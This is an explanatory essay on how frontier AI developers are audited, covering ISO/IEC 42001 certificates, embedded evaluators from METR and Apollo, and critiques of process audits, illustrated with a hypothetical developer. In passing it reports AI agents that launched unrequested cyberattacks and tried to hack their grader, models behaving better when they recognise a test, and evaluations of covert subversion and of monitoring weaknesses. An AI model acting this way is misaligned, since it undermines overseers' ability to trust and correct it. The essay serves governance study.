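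OpenAI's claim is the broadest because it covers models as well as products. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes a management system for its consumer and business products and models, in its role as "AI producer" and "AI provider". Schellman defines a producer as an organization that designs, develops, tests and deploys products or services that use AI. The page displays an "ISO 42001 Certified" badge but does not name the certifier. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), which lists what auditors have covered for each product, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

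Manfra (2024), head of risk and compliance at Google Cloud, announced Google Cloud's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in December 2024. Google now lists products in the certificate's scope and does not mention Google DeepMind, which trains the Gemini models. Microsoft and AWS also describe their certificates as covering products or services.

| Company | Certifier | Scope, as the company describes it |
|---|---|---|
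| Anthropic | Schellman | Its AI management system, listed under commercial products |
| OpenAI | Not named on its security page | Consumer and business AI products and models |
| Google | Not named on its ISO/IEC 42001 page | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace, the Gemini app |
| Microsoft | Mastermind | Azure AI Foundry Models, Security Copilot |
| AWS | Schellman | At first, four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |

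None of these descriptions makes clear whether the auditors looked at how the company decides to release a new frontier model, or at how its own engineers use unreleased models. Desai warns that if major risks fall outside the scope, customers may mistake a narrow finding for a broad endorsement.

Anyone who wants to know more needs the company's statement of applicability. ISO/IEC 42006 requires a certificate to identify the version of the statement it is based on, but a version number doesn't show which controls the company left out. Tesseract advises buyers to ask for the statement, the certificate number and the date the certifier was accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. Public registers are little help. The main international database does not let users list a certifier's certificates. Tesseract also searched the UK accreditation body's register nine months after the British Standards Institution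 announced that the body had accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001, and found no mention of the number 42001.

### How a catastrophic risk can pass

Suppose Larkspur seeks a certificate for the whole company, so nobody can accuse it of choosing a convenient scope. It scores each risk by multiplying likelihood by severity, each rated from one to five. A likelihood of one means a chance below 1% a year, and a severity of five means at least one death. Larkspur treats any score of five or less as acceptable if the head of product signs.

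The risk register still lists the second way around Heron's biology filter, which the engineers have not closed. An analyst gives it a severity of five, because an attack with a pathogen could kill a million people. She gives it a likelihood of one, because she thinks very few people would both find the gap and manage to make the weapon, so the score is five. The head of product accepts the risk, writes a paragraph explaining why, and signs.

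The auditor checks all this against clause 6. Larkspur has criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It has considered foreseeable misuse and the consequences for society, estimated a likelihood, compared the score with its criteria and obtained the required signature. A second analyst who follows the same method arrives at the same score. The auditor finds no nonconformity, and Larkspur gets its certificate.

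The method behind that score is badly flawed. If an attack has a 0.5% chance of happening each year and would kill a million people, the expected toll is 5,000 deaths a year. For a medical chatbot with the same chance of causing a single death, the expected toll is 0.005 deaths a year. Both risks score five because Larkspur's severity scale stops at one death.

An auditor could challenge the analyst's estimate if Larkspur's testers had written that they found the gap in an afternoon, because the standard requires realistic likelihoods and a process that can produce valid results. Without such evidence, she would be setting her own guess against the company's on a question she has no training to answer. She would have even less basis for rejecting Larkspur's criteria, since the standard lets each company set its own. A stricter rival that refuses to accept any risk of mass death but forgets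 to record one approval could receive a nonconformity when Larkspur receives none.

A certificate shows that, within a scope the company chose, auditors found a procedure for rating and accepting AI risks and found staff following it in the cases they examined. The company has therefore probably thought about its serious risks in an organized way, but the certificate doesn't show that the chance of a catastrophe is low, or even that the company considered every way one could happen.

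Certifiers sometimes acknowledge such limits. When EY CertifyPoint certified Google under ISO 9001, an older standard for quality management, it stated that the certificate does not express "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization". An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also doesn't help much in choosing between frontier developers, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all advertise one.

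### What certification still forces a company to do

A defender of certification could accept all of this and still think the process left Larkspur better off. Without the standard, the company's tolerance for mass death might have been an unspoken assumption among a few managers. Now the company has a written entry for the risk, with an owner, a score and a signature. A director who reads it can ask why the severity scale stops at one death, and if the analyst's successor halves the likelihood next year, the director can compare the new figure with the old one. The head of product may also think harder before signing, knowing that nobody else can take the blame.

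The review cycle helps most when something goes wrong without ending in disaster. For example, bioweapons filters were missing from contractor traffic at Anthropic for eleven months. If the certified scope covers that traffic, clause 10 would require the company to find out why nobody had noticed and to fix the cause. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires audit teams to be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system they came from. A company can learn from a catastrophe only after the harm has happened, so for the worst risks the cycle depends on near misses and on people who take them seriously.

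This is a good reason for a developer to get certified, but a weaker reason for anyone else to feel reassured, because most of the benefit depends on someone with power reading the records, and outsiders usually see little beyond the certificate. Developers could show outsiders more by publishing their risk criteria and statements of applicability, without details that would help an attacker. Researchers have studied whether the habits that certification encourages prevent accidents in workplaces with older kinds of certificate.

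### The European quality-management standard

The European Union has a related standard that leaves companies less freedom to choose their own aims. In July 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published the first standard meant to help companies comply with the EU AI Act. According to CEPA, it covers how providers of high-risk AI set up and record their quality controls. Once the European Commission formally recognizes the standard, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to comply. ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not confer that presumption, and CEPA expects many companies to adopt both standards.

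The European standard supports duties set by law, so a provider cannot satisfy it just by following its own aims. But it would have little effect on the decision to release Heron, because the Act's high-risk category mostly covers particular uses of AI, such as hiring or lending, and general-purpose models have separate rules. A bank that used Heron to decide on loans would be a more natural candidate for the standard than Larkspur. Even the bank would not yet be under strong pressure to adopt it, because the EU has postponed some of the most demanding high-risk obligations until 2027 and 2028.

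## The case for placing outside evaluators inside the company

A certifier who visits Larkspur once a year may arrive months after Heron's release and will learn about the decision mostly from what staff wrote down. Supporters of embedded evaluators want outsiders present while the company is still deciding. Their most prominent ally is Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should slow how quickly they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up.

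Outsiders would struggle to confirm such a slowdown from published documents. Amodei therefore wants every frontier developer to give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic committed to doing this whether or not its competitors did.

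Amodei bases part of his case on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks nobody had asked for and tried to hack the program grading their work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught this problem because it arose much earlier in development.

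### What continuing access could catch

Outside testers have often received a model only shortly before its public release, by which time the company's own staff may have been using it for a long time. Apollo Research adds that the danger depends partly on how the company responds to worrying behavior, which no model test covers.

Models also behave differently when they recognize a test. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which the nonprofit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who they appeared to be working for. The differences were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. A model might mistake embedded evaluators for employees, so they would probably learn more from records of its ordinary work than from questioning it.

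At Larkspur, an embedded evaluator could have been present in January, when engineers began using Heron on the company's own code. She could have read the reviewer's objection the week it was written and asked the manager what happened to it. An annual auditor could find the objection only if someone had kept it and the auditor thought to look for it.

Two short exercises give some evidence that inside access reveals real problems. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organization, later did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. Both companies could have passed a document review despite these vulnerabilities. But the exercises tested software, so they are weaker evidence that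 an inside evaluator would notice a bad release decision.

### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei's precedent for embedding evaluators is bank supervision. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency have long assigned teams of examiners to individual large banks, and some examiners work from offices inside the bank. They read internal reports, meet managers throughout the year, and study particular lines of business, such as trading or lending, in depth. When they find a weakness, they tell the bank to correct it and later check whether it has.

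A bank cannot make its examiners leave. If it ignores them, the regulator can order it to stop a practice, fine it, or remove its executives, and obstructing an examination can be a crime. A METR evaluator working inside Anthropic has an examiner's access but none of these powers. If she concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, Anthropic could release it anyway, and all she could do is tell the public.

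Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, considers the comparison with banking so misleading that it looks like an attempt to evade real oversight. That seems too harsh, since Amodei claimed only that banking offers a precedent for embedding evaluators. Still, the comparison could easily lead a reader to think that METR has some authority over Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects more broadly that an industry should not be left to police itself, particularly when the company proposing the rules is ahead of its competitors.

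The public can learn more from an embedded evaluator than from a bank examiner, because US rules keep most examination findings confidential, whereas METR can publish. Examiners' legal powers also don't guarantee that banks fix problems in time. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

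Amodei does not want the arrangement to stay voluntary. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Until such a law exists, the evaluator's position depends on what each company has agreed to.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can see roughly as much through its internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff.

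METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls within them. Amodei has said that the company may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. The limits on publication still matter. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

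These terms are better than the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR under the earlier terms, was based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions.

Anthropic does not pay METR. METR relies mainly on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use large numbers of free tokens, the units by which AI companies charge for their models.

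Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Faculty will try to provoke dangerous behavior from models, assess whether the models act as intended, and test safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

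That money could relieve a serious shortage of evaluators, but Accenture's independence is harder to judge than METR's. Anthropic holds that evaluators should have no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Accenture earns part of its income by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has commercial reasons to want the technology to look safe. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support them.

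### What the other developers have done

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same employee-level access on the day Amodei's essay appeared. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it.
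- METR will look for misbehavior that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

These are useful projects, but they fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives each organization the access it thinks a particular assessment needs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes this access as much more restrictive than employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but reaches the same judgment. He also thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, since its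 main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Under one of OpenAI's conditions, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This condition matters especially for a governance audit. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Suppose Larkspur had the same rule and the reviewer told an evaluator that her manager had suppressed her objection. Without an email or a second source, the evaluator could publish her account only if Larkspur confirmed it.

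Other developers have gone less far in public. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, the developer of Grok, responded favorably to Amodei's essay, according to Karpf. Google and Meta had already taken part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report assessed the risk from AI agents used inside four companies over a single month, so taking part did not amount to giving evaluators continuing access.

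### Testing what the developer claims

Evaluators who have access still need to decide how to use it. Someone who spends four months at a company looking for anything that seems wrong will collect a lot of impressions, but readers of her report will find it hard to tell which problems she would have noticed had they existed.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a more disciplined method, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims and publish the results. The principles cover the risk of losing control of models that scheme, meaning that they covertly subvert their developers to pursue unintended goals. Apollo calls the principles a minimal starting point and warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

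The OpenAI pilot shows how this works. Apollo will test four claims there:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, the company could detect that reasoning.

One clear case of attempted subversion in the company's logs would disprove the third claim. Finding no cases is harder to interpret, because the logs might look the same if models had attempted subversion in ways no one could detect. The third claim therefore depends on the fourth. The second claim has a similar weakness, since a model that recognizes a test may behave well until the test is over. An honest report would need to describe how thoroughly the evaluators searched and what they would probably have missed. Apollo has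 secured the right to discuss these limits.

This approach examines the danger more directly than a compliance review does. If Apollo verified all four claims, a reader would have some reason to think that OpenAI's models were less likely to act against the company, regardless of the quality of its paperwork. But none of the claims concerns a customer who wants to make a pathogen. At Larkspur, evaluators could confirm all four while the second way around Heron's biology filter still worked. The choice of claims therefore matters as much here as the choice of criteria does in an ordinary audit.

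A company could make claims about its governance too. Larkspur might claim that nobody used Heron internally before the safety committee had seen its test results. An evaluator with access to the server logs and the committee's papers could check this in an afternoon, and one counterexample would disprove it.

### Whether an insider can stay independent

Evaluators who spend months in a company may stop behaving like outsiders, and some critics think METR was never fully an outsider. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to step aside.

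Gyges also traces indirect financial links between Anthropic and METR. Coefficient Giving, a charity whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, financed the organization METR grew out of. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation program that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but concedes that this cannot be proved.

METR's defenders can point to its refusal of company money and its policy of disclosing any conflict it cannot remove. It has also disagreed with Anthropic in public, most notably over whether models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This is good evidence that METR is willing to publish unwelcome findings, but weaker evidence of how it would act if its continued access were at stake, because Anthropic can end the arrangement. Expelling METR would embarrass Anthropic,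 particularly after Amodei's essay, but letting an agreement lapse would attract less attention.

Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that putting auditors alongside employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around thirty AI companies, describes auditors getting a badge and a desk, going for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and finding it harder to criticize people who are almost their friends. This can happen without anyone intending it, so rules on shareholding or payment would not prevent it.

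Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people above all, since an auditor given a million documents can get no more done than one given none. The conversations that make an embedded evaluator useful are also likely to make her sympathetic to the company. To limit this, a company could rotate its evaluators, as bank regulators rotate their lead examiners, or keep their stays short. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI leave its evaluators little time to develop loyalty to the company, but also little time to learn how it makes decisions.

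The shortage of suitable people may be the hardest problem to fix quickly. Chiodo argues that an audit team should mirror the development team role for role, because it can't audit work that none of its members understand. METR has six people at Anthropic, which employs thousands. Gyges puts METR's entire staff at about 35 and doubts that more than a fraction of them evaluate models. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it has money to hire more evaluators, but training them takes longer than raising the money.

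Six people can do valuable work without matching Anthropic's whole workforce if they test a few important claims well. They may have the wrong skills for a governance audit, though. Organizations like METR are good at finding out what a model will do, but Homewood and colleagues noted that these organizations have no experience with compliance reviews. An expert in deceptive models might not think to compare eight release approvals with the server log, or to ask why the directors received a two-page paper two weeks late.

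## The case against relying on process audits

Suppose an auditor compares Larkspur's eight release approvals with the server log and finds that the chief executive signed every one before launch. A skeptic would ask whether Larkspur expected the auditor to check this. If so, the dates may show only that an assistant makes sure the signature comes first, which takes a minute and doesn't require the executive to read anything.

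Critics of auditing raised this objection about schools, hospitals and factories long before frontier developers existed. They generally accept that audits change organizations, but think the changes are mostly to the parts an auditor can see.

### Organizations that make themselves auditable

The best-known critic is Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) describes how, from the early 1980s, auditing spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment, and traces its rise to political demands for accountability and control. Auditors can't easily inspect the quality of teaching or medicine, so organizations produce things they can check, such as forms, targets and minutes.

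Power argues in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019) that organizations change themselves to be ready for audit, creating control systems and reporting structures that outsiders can inspect. The auditor then examines what the organization built for the audit. In *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture* (2026), the two anthropologists recall that the demands of measurement and audit in British universities took their own time away from teaching, research and looking after students.

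Before its first audit, Larkspur's safety committee might have argued for two hours and written down very little. Its minutes are now much better, with headings for objections and conditions. But members have learned that recording an unresolved disagreement leads to awkward questions, so they have the real argument privately before the meeting, and auditors won't find any record of it.

This can happen even if everyone at Larkspur is honest. Power argues that people who keep producing an audit trail come to treat it as a plain account of the facts, even when they know how much it leaves out. He also concedes that an audit trail can give a value visibility and practical force it would otherwise lack. Even if Larkspur added the heading for objections only to please the auditor, it could still prompt a nervous reviewer to speak. Some scholars, including Maltby in *There is no such thing as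 audit society*, doubt the whole diagnosis.

### Formal structure and daily work

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* how a company can have all the right committees and work without much reference to them. They distinguish an organization's formal structure (its offices, policies and programs) from its staff's daily work. Organizations adopt much of this structure because outsiders expect it, and having it brings legitimacy and money whether or not it helps the work.

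The expected structure often fits the work badly, so organizations loosen the connection between the two, which Meyer and Rowan call *decoupling*. Managers leave specialists alone, keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. Inspection becomes a ceremony, and Meyer and Rowan observe that accrediting agencies, boards and governments tend to accept credentials and vague goals at face value.

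Meyer and Rowan most expect formal procedures to drift away from daily work where outsiders find the output hard to judge, and research and development units are among their examples. Customers can tell within minutes whether a frontier developer's model writes good code, so managers probably watch that work closely. Hardly anyone can tell whether the company has made a catastrophe less likely. If Meyer and Rowan are right, Larkspur's procedures for improving Heron should match its daily work fairly closely, while its procedures for preventing disaster drift away from it.

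A decoupled company can still be safe, though. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organizations are less effective overall, and they point out that committed staff often make things work informally. Larkspur's engineers might keep Heron safe through habits that no procedure mentions, and a process audit would miss those habits.

Safety researchers describe a similar gap between work as documented and work as done. A procedure describes a task as its author imagined it, but the people doing the task have to cope with late deliveries, interruptions and deadlines. Larkspur's plan might call for two weeks of tests on the final version of Heron. That version arrives late, so the testers start on an earlier one and later repeat only the tests whose results they expect to change. This may be sensible. But if they report completing the planned two weeks of testing, an auditor who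 compares their summary with the plan will find no discrepancy.

Hummerdal, in *Safety Audits Differently*, reports complaints that audits encourage people to create "acceptable images of work" instead of improving the work. These complaints are anecdotal, but research by Ben Hutchinson, summarized by Bateman in the safety magazine *Safeguard*, similarly found that health and safety audits were poor at detecting the weak signals that precede a disaster and served more as a source of comfort. Even if auditors notice such signals, they may not report them. In a study of hospitals, Gelderen (2017) found that internal audits could identify an unsafe culture, but that board members complained such signals were missing from the reports.

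### The argument step by step

Put together, the skeptics' case runs as follows:

1. A process auditor mostly sees records, and what people say and do when they know she is there.
2. A company that faces regular audits learns what the auditor checks.
3. Producing what she checks usually costs far less than making the company safer.
4. A dangerous company can therefore pass almost as often as a safe one.
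5. A pass is evidence of safety only to the extent that dangerous companies pass less often than safe ones.
6. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the pass rates. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that Larkspur is dangerous. Safe companies pass the audit 95% of the time and dangerous ones 90% of the time. After a pass, the chance that Larkspur is dangerous is

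(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5%.

The observer has learned almost nothing from the audit. If dangerous companies passed only 30% of the time, a pass would lower the chance that this company is dangerous to about 3.4%, which would be useful information. Nobody has measured these pass rates for AI developers.

The weakest step in the argument is probably the claim that companies can easily fake evidence, because some evidence is hard to fake. Engineers rely on server logs for their own work, so a false log would cause them trouble, and an auditor who repeats a model test doesn't have to trust the company's summary. The argument therefore applies most strongly to short document reviews, such as the minimalist compliance review, and much less to the higher assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose. Even where it applies, a failed audit is just as informative as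 before, because a company that fails an audit it could easily have passed is probably in a poor state.

### Why AI makes the problem harder

Auditors in older industries can sometimes compare a risk with an accepted limit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of death as roughly the most that an industry may impose on a member of the public. No one has agreed on a limit for the risk of an AI developer causing mass deaths, so Larkspur could set its own and still get its certificate.

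An AI auditor also has no long accident record to check risk estimates against. Suppose twelve developers had each operated for three years without a catastrophe, or 36 company-years in total. If each company had a 2% chance of causing one every year, a clean record would still happen about 48% of the time (0.98 to the power of 36). Even a yearly risk of 8% would produce one about one time in twenty. These figures assume that the risk is constant and independent between companies, which is almost certainly false because the models keep changing, so the record is even less informative about next year.

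The organization changes too. A meat plant probably makes sausages much as it did at the last inspection, but Larkspur may have new models, a new safety framework and a different team applying it.

### What skeptics would do instead

Many skeptics would rather test the models and their safeguards. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes this approach, whose supporters argue that intervening when a company trains and releases a model can reduce the risks from its later uses. At Larkspur, a tester who gets around Heron's biology filter has found a problem, regardless of what the company recorded in its minutes.

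In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) doubt that uniform tests can work for general-purpose models, which people use in so many ways. They think such tests suit narrow products better, because an AI-assisted car brake can be tested the same way as any other brake. Their objection seems weaker for catastrophic risk, where testers can concentrate on a few terrible uses. Testers have more difficulty with models that only employees use and models that recognize when they are being tested.

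Another option is to send government inspectors who can demand evidence and punish the company for withholding it. American food inspection shows why legal powers may not be enough. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) reports that the Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors only once a year. In about half of these visits, the product line it had chosen to inspect wasn't running, so the inspector could only review paperwork. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors at every meat plant it oversaw, but they lacked the expertise to judge whether a plant's safety plan was any good and could only check whether the plant followed it. Without specialists, an AI inspectorate would also be limited to process audits, though with stronger legal powers.

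Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm without inspections, because it must pay for the harm it causes. This works poorly when the harm exceeds the company's value. If Larkspur is worth $50 billion and Heron contributes to a pandemic that does $5 trillion of damage, its owners can lose at most 1% of that amount. Lawsuits can also encourage the paperwork that skeptics dislike. Meyer and Rowan list the courts' definitions of negligence among the pressures that lead organizations to adopt formal structures, and Larkspur's lawyers would want a risk register to show a judge.

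### The case for overseeing a company's planning

Defenders of process audits can reply that every alternative has serious problems too, an argument Coglianese and Lazer make most carefully. A regulator can tell companies which technology to use, set limits on the harm they cause, or require them to plan by identifying their hazards, choosing controls and checking that the controls work. Coglianese and Lazer call the third approach *management-based regulation*.

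Requiring a particular technology works best when companies are similar and their methods are stable. Limits on harm work when the regulator can measure the harm cheaply. When neither condition holds, overseeing the company's planning may be the best option, since the company knows more about its hazards than the regulator does. Chemical accidents are the classic example because plants differ widely, accidents are rare, and no simple test can show that a plant handles its chemicals safely.

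Frontier AI fits this description fairly well. The American rule on chemical accidents covered more than 25,000 sites, too many for officials to know each one. But there are only about a dozen frontier developers, so a well-staffed regulator could study them individually. The better reason to rely on the companies' own planning is that their technology changes faster than anyone can write detailed rules.

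Coglianese and Lazer model a company that may not plan honestly. It first decides whether to study its risks, and then whether to act on what it finds. Suppose a study of how people could misuse Heron costs $5 million, and Larkspur expects to gain $2 million by acting on it. Larkspur will do the study only if it expects a penalty of more than $3 million for skipping it. Suppose the study then shows that Heron needs a safeguard that would cost $40 million more than it brings in. Larkspur will install the safeguard only if it expects a penalty of more than $40 million for doing nothing.

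If the fine is $100 million and Larkspur has a 20% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is $20 million. That is less than the safeguard costs, so Larkspur will leave it out. If an auditor raises the chance to 60%, the expected penalty becomes $60 million and Larkspur will include the safeguard. This answers the skeptics' claim that it is cheaper to look safe than to be safe, but only where a bad audit result can lead to a penalty. Most of the audits AI developers have accepted so far are voluntary, and the main consequence of failing one is embarrassment.

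Under this model, a company that expects regulators to make it act on an expensive finding also has a reason not to look for one, or to hide it. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that the hazards only an expert insider would notice are often those the company can most easily conceal.

The evidence on process audits from food safety is mixed. In the late 1990s, the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify where contamination could occur, set limits at those points and monitor them. The prevalence of *Salmonella* fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product, although other causes may have contributed. But when officials reviewed 47 plants in depth, they found significant violations at 44. The rules may have helped even though most of these plants were breaking them, which suggests that an audit result can be a poor guide to safety, whether a plant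 passes or fails. Officials could see the improvement only because they could test meat for *Salmonella*, and an AI regulator cannot measure the risk of catastrophe by taking samples.

*Culture follows structure*, by HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, is more confident. It credits aviation, nuclear power and rail with "transformative reductions in harm" after they made safety management a legal requirement. But aviation authorities can also ground aircraft and learn from frequent minor incidents, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the management systems. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash conclude that management-based strategies can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the main way of protecting the environment.

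Each side could be right about its main point. Overseeing a developer's planning might be the best thing a regulator can do, and the public might still learn little about the chance of a catastrophe from a good audit result.

### What each side predicts

People who work with audits don't agree on what would count as failure. Risktec's *Internal auditing of process safety* describes a survey in which around 86% of respondents thought internal auditing was effective, but only about 30% agreed that a major accident after an audit would mean the audit had failed. This is a reason to set out what each side should expect before looking at the evidence.

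| Question | Skeptics expect | Defenders expect |
|---|---|---|
| Do records match daily work? | Records stay in good order while practice departs from them | Interviews and walkthroughs expose large gaps, and companies close them |
| What is in the risk register? | Familiar risks with acceptable scores; the worst are missing or underrated | Hazards the company would not have looked for otherwise |
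| What happens to staff objections? | People soften them or settle them off the record | More of them reach directors once someone checks the route |
| Do audited workplaces have fewer accidents? | No, after allowing for the fact that safer companies seek audits | Yes, especially where regulators enforce the rules |
| What did auditors find before major accidents? | Little that related to the cause | The relevant weakness, which managers then failed to fix |
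| Do audit results predict how well AI safeguards withstand attack? | Barely | Companies with worse results have weaker safeguards |

The accident figures may not reflect the risk of a rare failure that destroys a plant, because a company can prevent falls and cuts without addressing that risk. Warnings that managers ignored would also be mixed evidence, since they would show that auditors can find important problems, but finding them doesn't make a company safer unless managers act.

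## How far documents, interviews and walkthroughs reveal what people do

Skeptics expect Larkspur's records to stay in good order while its practice departs from them. An auditor who reads only the records cannot tell whether the skeptics are right. She has to compare the records with other evidence, mostly from talking to people and watching them work. Auditors have well-tried methods for this, though simple arithmetic shows how much those methods can miss.

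### Planning from the riskiest decision

An auditor with six weeks at Larkspur can't examine everything. In the public draft of its current auditing guidelines, ISO advises her to plan around risk. Before she arrives, she should ask which risks the company has identified and how it deals with them, and work out who really makes the important decisions.

Larkspur's riskiest decision was to launch Heron with a known way around its biology filter. That decision was sound only if the testers examined the version that customers got, the safety committee knew about the gap, and the engineers closed it within thirty days. For each of these conditions, the auditor writes down which record should exist and who would know if it were wrong. That gives her a short list of documents and people to ask for. If she asked for "all safety documentation" instead, she would spend most of her six weeks sorting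 files.

### What published documents can show

She starts with what Larkspur has published, which is all that most outsiders see. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is a good test of how much anyone can learn this way. Researchers from SaferAI, an organization that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the practice, 25% for a sketchy mention and 75% for substantial detail, and wording such as "we may" scores lower than "we will".

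For example, the part of the governance score on decision-making has four equally weighted criteria. Anthropic scored 50% for naming an owner for each risk, 0% for having a management risk committee, 75% for rules on whether to go ahead with a model, and 50% for incident procedures, for an average of 44%.

The study first appeared in December 2025. These are the scores from its 2026 revision, with the best governance score first:

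| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Analyzing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
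| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall.

A low score is hard to interpret, because a company that doesn't mention a practice may still follow it. Google DeepMind named three internal councils in version 2.0 of its framework. In version 3.0 it mentions only an "appropriate governance function", and its score for advisory bodies fell, though the councils may still meet. Seven frameworks, including Amazon's and Meta's, score zero on internal audit, but large listed companies often have internal auditors whom they wouldn't think to mention in a document about AI.

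A practice missing from a company's framework sometimes appears in a different document. Anthropic published research in 2022 on searching for unexpected dangers in its models, but the study gave the company no credit because Anthropic's framework doesn't mention such searches, and the research might have been a single experiment. A framework may also omit a practice because the company doesn't follow it, or because lawyers advised leaving it out, since a detailed promise is easier to break and to sue over.

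Published commitments can also overstate what a company does. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The scores also measure whether a company has made a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good, so a company can score well for setting a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. Stelling and colleagues accept that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell a careful company that publishes little from a careless one that publishes a lot.

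An auditor with access can ask about anything the documents leave out. If Larkspur's framework doesn't name anyone who can halt a release, she can ask who has that authority and when they last used it. If the company refuses to answer without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that she draw an adverse inference, meaning that she counts the refusal against the company, as financial auditors already do.

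### Reading the internal record

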